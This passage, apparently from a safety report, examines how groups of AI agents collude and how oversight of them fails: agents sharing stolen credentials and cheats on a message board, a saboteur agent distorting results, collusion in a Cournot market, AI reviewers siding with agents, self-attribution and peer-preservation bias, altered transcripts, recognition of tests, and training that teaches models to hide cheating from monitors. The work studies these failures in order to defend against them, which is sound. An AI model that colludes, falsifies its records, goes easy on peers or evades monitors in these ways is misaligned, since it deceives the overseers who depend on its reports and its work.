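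Agents sometimes listened to an objection. One agent had found access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for the data. It first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped it. Although the second agent objected to deceiving a person, it had itself found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to attack the site with malicious datasets.

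No agent alerted a human. A search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns to the message board instead, where only other agents were likely to read them. One of these agents called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in a log.

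The search may have missed some cases, though it seems unlikely to have missed many attempts to call for help. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This made its accounts too favourable to the agents, and a call for help would have reflected well on an agent.

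The contrast with DeepMind's whistleblowers probably has several causes. DeepMind's agents had an official place to report bugs, and they were competing, so each false proof took a problem away from an honest agent. On OpenAI's message board, agents hoped that a successful cheat would help all of them, and most had found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat. Agents may therefore be more willing to report a rival than a partner. If so, peer reporting will be weakest against collusion, where every member of the group gains.

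One proposed remedy is to reward agents for reporting violations. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests a bounty for any agent whose report an overseer confirms, as well as dedicated observers that have no stake in the market and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. The reports needn't be perfectly accurate, since the risk of exposure could itself deter agents. However, a bounty could give agents a reason to wait if it rewards a proven violation more than an early warning, and Vaid's results suggest that waiting makes a warning much less effective.

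### Agents with the power to act

In the DeepMind experiment, whistleblowers had no power to enforce the rules. An experiment in the blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* (2026) gave a team of agents some of that power. Six agents worked on a scientific study, with one as coordinator and one as auditor, while secret instructions led another to distort the results. The experiment used a single model and had 11 trials, five of them without a saboteur, so its results are only illustrative.

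In one trial, the auditor found the distortion in the saboteur's code before the code had produced any data. The coordinator ordered a correction six times, but the saboteur refused, so the team left out the saboteur's data and submitted an incomplete study. In another trial, the coordinator and the saboteur each wrote software to undo the other's changes. The power to act was most dangerous when the saboteur was the auditor. It altered the other agents' code at least six times, and its version remained at the end.

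The team was easier to fool when the saboteur was open about what it had done. In one trial, the saboteur documented its distortion and described it as a scientific correction. The auditor accepted this because the numbers were consistent. The explanation made the bad work more acceptable, as persuasive comments did in the chains of Gemini agents.

Separate checkers have similar weaknesses. Hu and colleagues had verifier agents accept or reject code before delivery. The verifiers blocked most of the cheats, but most verifiers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests. The verifiers that let almost no cheats through also rejected some genuine solutions. Asking the coding agents to review their own work reduced cheating for every model tested, but most still cheated sometimes.

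### Taking rejected work out of view

Most shared records label rejected work as rejected but leave it where other agents can read it. If the label doesn't stop agents from copying the work, an operator may also need to remove it from view. Vaid calls for experiments on this, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

The formula for spread gives a rough estimate of how much removing cheats could help. If a verifier removes 90% of cheats and 20% of honest solutions from the shared record, the factor falls to (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.2), or one eighth, of its former value. In the example with hard problems, it would drop from about 1.7 to 0.2, so cheating would die out. This assumes that agents see only the shared record. DeepMind's agents also passed the trick on in private messages, so the verifier would have to cover those too.

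An operator would have to check work before other agents can see it. Vaid recommends accepting a submission only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before it is accepted. Until the check is complete, the submission could wait in a separate store. Rejected work should stay there, hidden from the agents but available to investigators, who will need it to work out what happened.

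Removing rejected work from the shared library would prevent agents from auditing it, and one of DeepMind's whistleblowers discovered the cheat by reading that library. An operator could give a few auditing agents access to the rejected work and keep it from the agents that do the tasks. Honest solutions that a verifier wrongly rejects would also disappear, so the agents that wrote them would need a way to appeal.

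Agents that have seen a cheat still have it in their context, which is a reason to replace them with fresh ones. The cause of the cheating also has to be removed. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Repairing the test would remove the need to cheat.

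## Who should oversee the agents, and do enforced rules change their behaviour?

Vaid's agents cheated to pass a faulty test, which can be repaired. In a market, agents may break the rules because it is profitable, so an overseer has to make it unprofitable. *Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, reports an experiment on whether software that enforces rules does this better than written instructions.

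### How two firms can divide a market

The experiment used a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. Two agents each ran a firm that could make products A and B. One firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but they could see past prices, sales and market shares.

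Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, so that each sells only the product it makes cheaply. In an earlier experiment by Lin and others, which this one builds on, the price of each product starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit sold. If each firm maximises its own profit given its rival's sales, it sells about 47 units of the product it makes cheaply and 27 of the other, both at about $63, and earns about $1,440 a round. If the firms divide the market, each sells 60 units of one product at $70 and earns $1,800.

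The researchers measured this with a concentration index. For each product, they squared each firm's share of sales and added the squares. An even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, a 90/10 split gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a monopoly gives 1. Some concentration occurs without collusion, because the cheaper producer sells more even when both firms compete. In the example it has 64% of sales, which gives an index of 0.54. The researchers therefore measured how far each run's index exceeded the competitive level. They combined this with a measure of how much each firm specialised to score every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

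### No rules, a written ban and enforced rules

All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. In one set of runs, they had no other rules. In another, their instructions also banned collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions.

The remaining runs used a rule graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and what moves it from one status to the next. A firm starts in good standing and can receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension during which it sells nothing. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit, then rise to 75% and 100%. A firm that stops dividing the market for two rounds can earn a credit that reduces its fine.

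Two programs apply the file. The Oracle searches the public sales figures for signs of collusion, such as high concentration or firms that change their output together. It uses fixed formulas and no language model, so an agent's arguments can't change its findings. The Controller then imposes the penalty the file prescribes and records it in a log that can't be changed later.

| | No rules | Written ban | Rule graph |
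|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

If the competitive level was 0.54, as in the example, the average concentration index was about 0.80 without rules and 0.63 with the rule graph.

The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model paired with itself and with the other two. The rule graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher for collusion with the ban (3.6) than without it (2.9). Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, so using agents from different companies instead of copies of one model may not reduce collusion.

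### Whether the fines made the difference

Besides fines, the rule graph gave each agent a notice of its status every round. An agent in trouble also got advice to recover by diversifying across products, which lowers the collusion score. The written ban also prohibited specialising, but agents under it were never told that their own sales looked suspicious. The experiment therefore can't separate the threat of a fine from the effect of repeated, specific advice. Separating them would require another set of runs with the notices but no fines.

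The score also misses some kinds of collusion. If both firms in the example sold 30 units of each product, the price would be $70, as in a divided market, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than it earns by competing. Yet the index would be 0.50, lower than under competition. The firms' total profit fell by 16% with the rule graph, but the drop could be due to fines as well as lower prices, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained.

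The threat of punishment also did not make most agents comply from the start. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The rules seem to have worked mainly because agents were caught and corrected. No run included firms known to be honest, so the experiment can't show how often the Oracle would punish an innocent one.

A market with two firms that can't message each other is also much simpler than a real one. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and they want to test larger groups of agents that can communicate.

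### How large a penalty has to be

The condition for the hauliers' deposits applies to any penalty on an agent that cares only about profit:

p × S > G

where p is the probability that the overseer detects the violation and enforces the penalty, S is the size of the penalty and G is again the gain. If a violation is worth 10 and the overseer catches a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be above 40, because 10 / 0.25 = 40. If the overseer catches only a tenth, it has to be above 100.

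In the Cournot example, a firm gains about $356 a round by dividing the market. A fine of 35% takes $630 of its $1,800 profit, so it removes the gain only if the firm is fined in more than 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. The threshold is about 26% for a fine of 75% and about 20% for a fine of 100%. The lowest fine would therefore deter few firms by itself unless the Oracle caught most of the collusion.

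An alert that nobody acts on, such as OpenAI's in June, adds nothing to p.

### What a penalty means to an agent that owns nothing

Agents have no money of their own, so the owner pays any fine. The Cournot agents had a reason to respond because their instructions made profit the goal and the notices showed what they had lost. A fine may not change the behaviour of an agent with another goal. For example, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, and a fine on OpenAI would not have made passing any harder.

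Disqualification would have, but fear of the scorer didn't make the agents stop cheating. Instead, they tried to lower p in the formula: they tried to find out how the scorer worked and practised falsifying their transcripts. A heavier penalty gives an agent more reason to obey but also to disable the detector, so an overseer should secure the detector before raising the penalty. The Oracle faced no such threat, because the Cournot agents could only choose quantities and write notes to themselves.

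Some of OpenAI's agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the others. A penalty on one agent won't deter it if the group still benefits. Suspension does little to deter an agent whose run is about to end, especially if the operator can start another copy.

A penalty can still work through the people responsible for the agent. An owner that keeps paying fines has a reason to retrain, replace or restrict the agent. *Institutional AI* also suggests that developers could use the record of penalties as feedback in training. In both cases, someone at the company must be responsible for acting on the penalties.

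### Duties without a named owner

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the Oxford and SaferAI analysis that Help Net Security described, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined who has such jobs. They described a typical AI developer, based on the safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents that companies publish. For each safety measure, they asked who can act, what information that person receives and what could prevent the action from working.

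They found four duties to which the documents assign no particular person or team:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, as Help Net Security notes. The documents also name one role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit, but nobody who can withdraw it. Companies may have filled these roles without saying so, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders can't hold anyone to a duty without knowing who has it.

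Even a correct decision can come too late. Carlucci and colleagues describe an overseer who rightly decides to shut an agent down but has to wait for slow approval, and another whose warning gets stuck in a queue. The second case resembles what happened to the early warnings about OpenAI's first message board.

Safeguards can also weaken while everyone does a reasonable job. In the analysis, the same policies set the agent's permissions, the standard for human review and the threshold for alerts. If managers relax those policies to speed up work, all three safeguards weaken together. A monitor tuned to one model can become outdated as soon as a new model replaces it. Human reviewers also tend to read an agent's explanation along with its code, so they check whether the code does what the agent claims instead of judging it independently. Over months, code and tests written by agents become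 the standard for judging later work, and any consistent mistakes become part of that standard.

These are possible failures, and nobody has measured how often they happen. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's daily work, and they used AI models to suggest some of the failures. They also modelled a single coding agent, so a company could fill every gap they found and still have nobody responsible for watching how its agents behave as a group.

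They suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The figures would include the share of agents' activity that the company monitors, the number of exceptions to its access rules and the time from an alert to an intervention. This summer, the time from alert to intervention would have been under an hour for AISI and about three weeks for OpenAI.

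### An investigation on the company's terms

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every case in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. It also wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them closely. In a report in May, METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

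An investigation of this kind would establish what the agents did and whether they colluded, and then trace the behaviour to its cause in training. Investigators might retrain a model without part of its training data, for example, to see whether the behaviour disappears. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues in July and August fell well short of that:

| What METR asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
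|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| The ability to run the models involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts from datasets that OpenAI assembled, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search for causes in the training data | Out of scope |
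| An assessment of the developer's planned fixes | Out of scope |

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gave it as only 7 to 13 July, the dates of nearly all the transcripts. The agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company had handled the incident. OpenAI added a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, since many of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible, but the answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI.

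OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from agents' chains of thought, while the investigators' private report to the company had over 100. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. METR's standing policy is to refuse payment for such work but accept free use of a company's models. When the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report discloses.

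METR's investigators also admit to a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell how much it mattered, but the report did include findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Platformer points out that nobody had required the company to release so much detail.

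METR worked under stricter terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026).

In a separate pilot, OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access but disclosed less to the public. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the company's internal code and documents between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that couldn't disclose where the company had made redactions.

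### What companies have promised and what the law requires

In September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

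In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues the agreements break Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry and knew how such arrangements operate.

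Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that members of an assessment team often need OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI can choose which employees the team talks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic either. However, the assessors' own announcements contain many of the terms it objects to. OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to competitors.

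OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without an invitation from the developer, either itself or through independent experts. The Commission can do this to check whether the developer is following the law or to investigate a serious risk, and it can demand access to the model.

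These arrangements differ in how far they reach groups of agents:

| Arrangement | Legally required? | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's November agreements | No | Mostly individual models, though METR could find group behaviour in the training run |
| White House accord | No | Each company's own controls |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Catastrophic risks from a company's models, including its internal use of them |
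| Article 92 of the AI Act | Yes | One general-purpose model, probably including how copies of it interact |

METR's assessment could be the most informative about groups of agents, because OpenAI has already found unauthorised communication between agents in one of its training runs. METR would have to compare transcripts across the run to see this communication.

None of the four arrangements suits a group like the hauliers' agents, which belong to six firms and may run on several companies' models. An assessor at one developer would see only the agents running on that developer's models. Competition authorities could investigate the hauliers but would need records from all six firms.

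### How an overseer can lose its independence

Economists call a regulator captured when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, which can happen without bribery. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. A company that negotiates separately with each evaluator can also give the most access to whichever one it finds easiest to deal with.

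Assessors can also have financial conflicts of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which counts in its favour, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason not to offend that company. Thezvi also considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work, since its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

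Employees can also become less willing to help assessors. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three safety researchers over how they had shared information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be careful about what they tell an assessor.

Capture of the overseer weakens deterrence even if the monitors work perfectly. If an overseer catches a quarter of violations but ignores half of those it catches, the probability of punishment falls from 25% to 12.5%. Deterring a violation worth 10 to an agent then takes a penalty above 80 instead of 40.

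The danger grows when one body writes the rules, watches the agents and decides on penalties for a whole market. The rule graph offers some protection because its software can impose only the penalties in the public file. Every log entry also carries a code calculated from that file, so an overseer can't secretly change the rules during a run. But the code doesn't show whether the rules were fair. An operator that profits from one large customer could set the thresholds so that this customer's agents never reach them.

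Several overseers are harder for a company to capture than one, provided the company doesn't choose them all. A regulator could assign assessors to companies and pay the assessors from a mandatory fee on all developers, so that no assessor would depend on a single company for access or income. A public body could also assess the companies itself, which would remove the commercial pressure. But AISI's tests this summer showed that a government institute can lose control of agents too, so the public body would also need an outside overseer.

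Confidentiality makes capture hard to detect. If only the auditor sees the full data, as Carlucci and colleagues propose, the public has to trust the auditor. Apollo Research's terms partly address this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it can't establish independently and OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can't publish it but can report the refusal.

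## How can AI monitors and red-teamers themselves fail?

Even a fully independent overseer can be wrong, because it relies on AI models to read transcripts and run tests. An operator can measure a monitor's ordinary error rate and allow for it, but this is much harder if several monitors miss the same cases or if a reviewer favors the agent it is reviewing.

### Monitors that miss the same cases

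Suppose a company has three monitors read every transcript, and each misses 20% of the misbehaviour. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of it (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that a quarter of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of cheating that was absent from all their training data. All three then fail together on 5% of cases. On the other 95%, each monitor misses about 15.8% independently, which keeps its total at 20%. The share of cases that all three miss is

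0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054

or about 5%, nearly seven times as many as before. This is a correlated failure, in which several monitors or agents fail together because they share a cause. More monitors hardly help. Ten independent ones would all miss about one case in ten million, but with the common cause the figure never falls below 5%.

Combining models from different families, as Anderson recommends, may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than others. Accuracy had a larger effect on that leaderboard, where the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes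 even when different companies had built them.

The 60% can't replace the quarter in the example, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The calculation depends on how often both are wrong about the same case. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The graders gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A monitor might overlook an agent's faulty reasoning for the same reason.

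*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. So even if each monitor misses fewer cases, the group might catch no more than before. If each of the three monitors missed only 10% of cases, but half of those misses had a common cause, all three would still miss the same 5% or so of cases.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI investigators and the judge in its audit of Claude Opus 5 were all Claude models, and the investigators held about 3,200 sessions with Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier audit, argues that agreement between closely related evaluators may only reflect their shared assumptions. The judge, Mythos 5, rated Opus 5 as better behaved than Mythos 5 on most measures, so it wasn't just favouring itself. But the audit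 could still have missed a fault that every Claude model overlooks.

Monitors from different model families can also share a weakness. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that AI monitors tend to react to particular phrases and miss misbehaviour that becomes clear only over the whole run. It also finds that monitors often disagree about the same reasoning, so a second monitor can still help. However, no mix of models will catch a harmful task divided among several agents if each monitor reads one transcript at a time, so operators also need network logs and pooled counts.

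An operator can estimate how much two monitors' misses overlap by giving both the same transcripts of known misbehaviour. If each independently misses 20 of 100 cases, they should miss about four of the same cases. With the common cause in the example, they would miss about seven of the same cases. A difference of three could easily be chance, so the operator would need several hundred known cases to detect it, more than METR's 103 natural examples of reward hacking.

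### Reviewers that side with the agent

Wijk and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading in their Hugging Face investigation, sided with the agents under review. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and described the change as harmless. The AI analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

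The analysts also made errors that had nothing to do with taking sides. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts wrote well over 1,000 pages, so the investigators often had to trust work they couldn't check. The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

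Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that helped one another might have encouraged the AI analysts to do the same. The investigators noticed no lies, but they are not confident they would have caught one. A simpler possible explanation for the favourable accounts is that the model absorbed the viewpoint of whatever it was reading, without meaning to deceive anyone.

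A model from another company would at least have had no copies of itself to protect, but OpenAI would probably have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts. It is also unclear how much using an outside model would have helped. Hall and Thompson ask whether a model can fairly audit others from the same company, but their first experiments don't address this.

An overseer can test for this kind of bias by including some transcripts that people have already read closely and comparing the AI's account with theirs. If the AI describes known deception as an honest mistake, the overseer shouldn't trust its accounts of the other transcripts.

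### Models that judge their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. They asked ten models to rate actions such as writing code or responding to a scam email. In some trials, a user presented the action in a fresh conversation. In others, the same action appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work.

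AI monitors can be too lenient when they judge their own work. In a coding test, models that rated code in a fresh conversation separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When models wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the AUROC fell to 0.89. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve code written in response to malicious instructions if it appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had apparently leaked the document itself. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

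Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that Mythos Preview favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. A developer that tests for favouritism only by changing the label could therefore wrongly conclude that a model judges its own work fairly.

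The bias was strongest when a model had just produced the action it was judging. Developers often test monitors on stored examples written by other models or people, so their tests can make self-review look more reliable than it is. They can easily reduce the bias by having the model judge each action in a fresh conversation, although this doesn't remove any blind spots that the reviewer shares with the agent.

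A reviewer may also go easy on an agent when it knows a bad score will have serious consequences. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of an earlier study, had five models assess another agent whose poor results should have led to its shutdown. The models biased their assessments in the agent's favour, especially when records described it as a good colleague. Four of the models also assessed a human employee who would lose their job over a bad score, and were about as lenient. This suggests the models weren't especially loyal to other AI systems. The samples were large enough to show the direction of the effect but not its size.

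An operator could avoid some of this leniency by not telling the reviewer what will happen to the agent. It could also replace reviewers that have worked with the same agents for a long time.

Agents given a choice of monitor may pick a lenient one. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), agents could report their own misbehaviour to one of several monitors, and most models consistently chose the most lenient. Some said an AI monitor would be more efficient than a person. Requiring or rewarding reports increased reporting, but not for moderate or severe misbehaviour. Operators should therefore assign monitors themselves and not rely on agents to report their own serious misbehaviour.

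### Altered records

An accurate and impartial monitor will still reach the wrong conclusion if the transcript is false. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had altered parts of over 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, so that those parts showed one action when the agent had taken another. All the alterations they found were small experiments and easy to spot. But if an agent used the same ability to hide a serious violation, a monitor could rate the transcript as harmless, and investigators who later relied on that transcript would make the same mistake.

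The investigators looked for subtler alterations and found none. They accept that successful tampering might leave no trace, but argue that it would be far more sophisticated than the crude experiments they saw, and that if agents had been working toward it, they would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts. The argument is reasonable, but it can't exclude a rare success.

They also took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the gaps seem to have innocent causes, such as an agent's sandbox restarting, but frequent innocent gaps make it harder to notice a deliberate one.

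The message board might not have been reliable either. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Agents had tried to delete messages earlier, but the investigators never saw an attempt succeed and think it unlikely that agents changed the board much.

A log that agents can't tamper with would prevent most of these problems. In the DeepMind plan, the market's software writes the log, but this would fail if agents could take over the computer that stores it. The log would therefore need its own machine and passwords. Even then, the log could not be used to verify an agent's chain of thought, because only the model produces that.

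Agents' actions may also never reach a monitor. In *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI's agents could slip past its monitor*, Constantin (2026) reports that outside evaluators found such gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring and that the company says it has fixed them.

### Agents that recognise a test

Red-teaming can fail even when the records are accurate, because an agent that notices a test may behave better than usual. AISI looked for this in 2026 when it gave Claude models AI safety research to do and checked whether they sabotaged it. Anthropic published the results:

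| Model | Correctly told real use from an imitation | Continued sabotage already under way | Partly refused to help with safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

In the recognition test, AISI showed each model a real transcript and an imitation and asked which was which, so guessing would have scored 50%. Opus 5 did best, at 95%. But it raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 9.8% of ordinary runs and 2.8% of runs where AISI had it continue from a transcript that already contained sabotage.

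The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it, or think about it without writing it down. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, Mythos Preview's internal activity showed it privately considering that it might be in a test. Anthropic likewise says that Mythos 5 often recognised tests or thought about being graded without always saying so.

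In one example from the audit of Opus 5, Anthropic gave an early version of the model some expenses to check, without mentioning a grader. The model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote that it would point this out. Meanwhile, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care". The model then reported the inflated total without mentioning the double-counting. The tool's translations may be wrong, but a monitor that read only the written reasoning would have had no hint of a grader.

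How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. Schoen and others changed how often a model acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about testing in its chain of thought. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention testing often behave more safely. But Knecht and others found that adding or removing such thoughts had little or no effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. These experiments concern thoughts that models write down, so they provide little evidence about the effects of silent recognition.

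If recognition does improve behaviour, it can make an agent look much safer than it is. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of all tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate m in the rest. Testers will then observe misbehaviour in a share

(1 − r) × m

of their tests. If the agent recognises 90% of tests and otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, they would need about 3,000 tests instead of 300. If the agent recognises every test, no number will be enough.

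In AISI's tests, Opus 5 continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 runs, but AISI also can't tell how much of this restraint would remain in real use.

Developers mainly respond to models recognising tests by making the tests more realistic. Anthropic gave Opus 5 working tools on isolated computers and started some scenarios from real sessions. AISI credits its new methods for how rarely models mentioned testing, but the models could still identify the tests when asked. Realism may therefore make models less likely to mention a test without making the test much harder to recognise.

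Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem, but an agent may mistake real work for a test and do real damage. This may have happened in AISI's runs in July.

### Training that teaches concealment

Once a monitor can detect cheating, a developer may be tempted to use it in training to penalise whatever it flags. This also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task scores an average of 4 points, an undetected cheat scores 10, and a detected cheat scores 0. If the monitor catches 80% of open cheats, open cheating averages 2 points, which is worse than honesty. But if a model learns to hide its intentions and the monitor then catches only 20% of its cheats, cheating averages 8 points, so training will favour hidden cheating.

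In a 2025 study, Baker and others at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning but went on cheating. The monitor raised fewer alarms, so anyone judging the training by the number of alarms would have thought it had worked.

Anderson extends the argument to groups of agents. He expects that adding another AI grader will not prevent collusion as long as collusion earns a high reward, because agents will learn to collude less openly or work together to deceive the grader. He offers no experiment to support this.

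He adds that the pressure to hide might arise even if nobody intends it. For example, a developer might never use a monitor in training but discard every model version that the monitor flags. The remaining versions will be those that behave well and those that hide their misbehaviour, and the monitor can't distinguish between them.

The safest policy is to keep the monitor out of training and use it only to alert people. The developer then can't use its best detector to remove the misbehaviour directly. It has to find out why cheating is rewarded and fix the task or the reward, which takes longer. In the example, a grader that gave cheats no points would remove the reason to hide them.

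A compromise would be to train against one monitor and keep another in reserve to check the result. This works only if the second monitor detects what the model has learned to hide from the first, so the check will be weakest when both monitors miss the same behavior. *Institutional AI* suggests using penalties as training feedback, which carries the same risk, especially if the Oracle is the only check on the agents afterwards.

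So far, agents are not very good at hiding from monitors when told to. In one test, Anthropic told Opus 5 to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The model succeeded in about 4% to 5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, more often than earlier Opus models but much less often than Mythos Preview. In a second test, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, the model was only following an instruction in these tests, and months of training against a particular monitor might produce a model that is better at evasion.

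A model's reasoning can also become harder to monitor even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning contained more jargon and was harder to interpret than earlier models' reasoning. It did not clearly see the same drift during Opus 5's training, so the problem doesn't necessarily grow with each new model.

### Auditors that refuse to work

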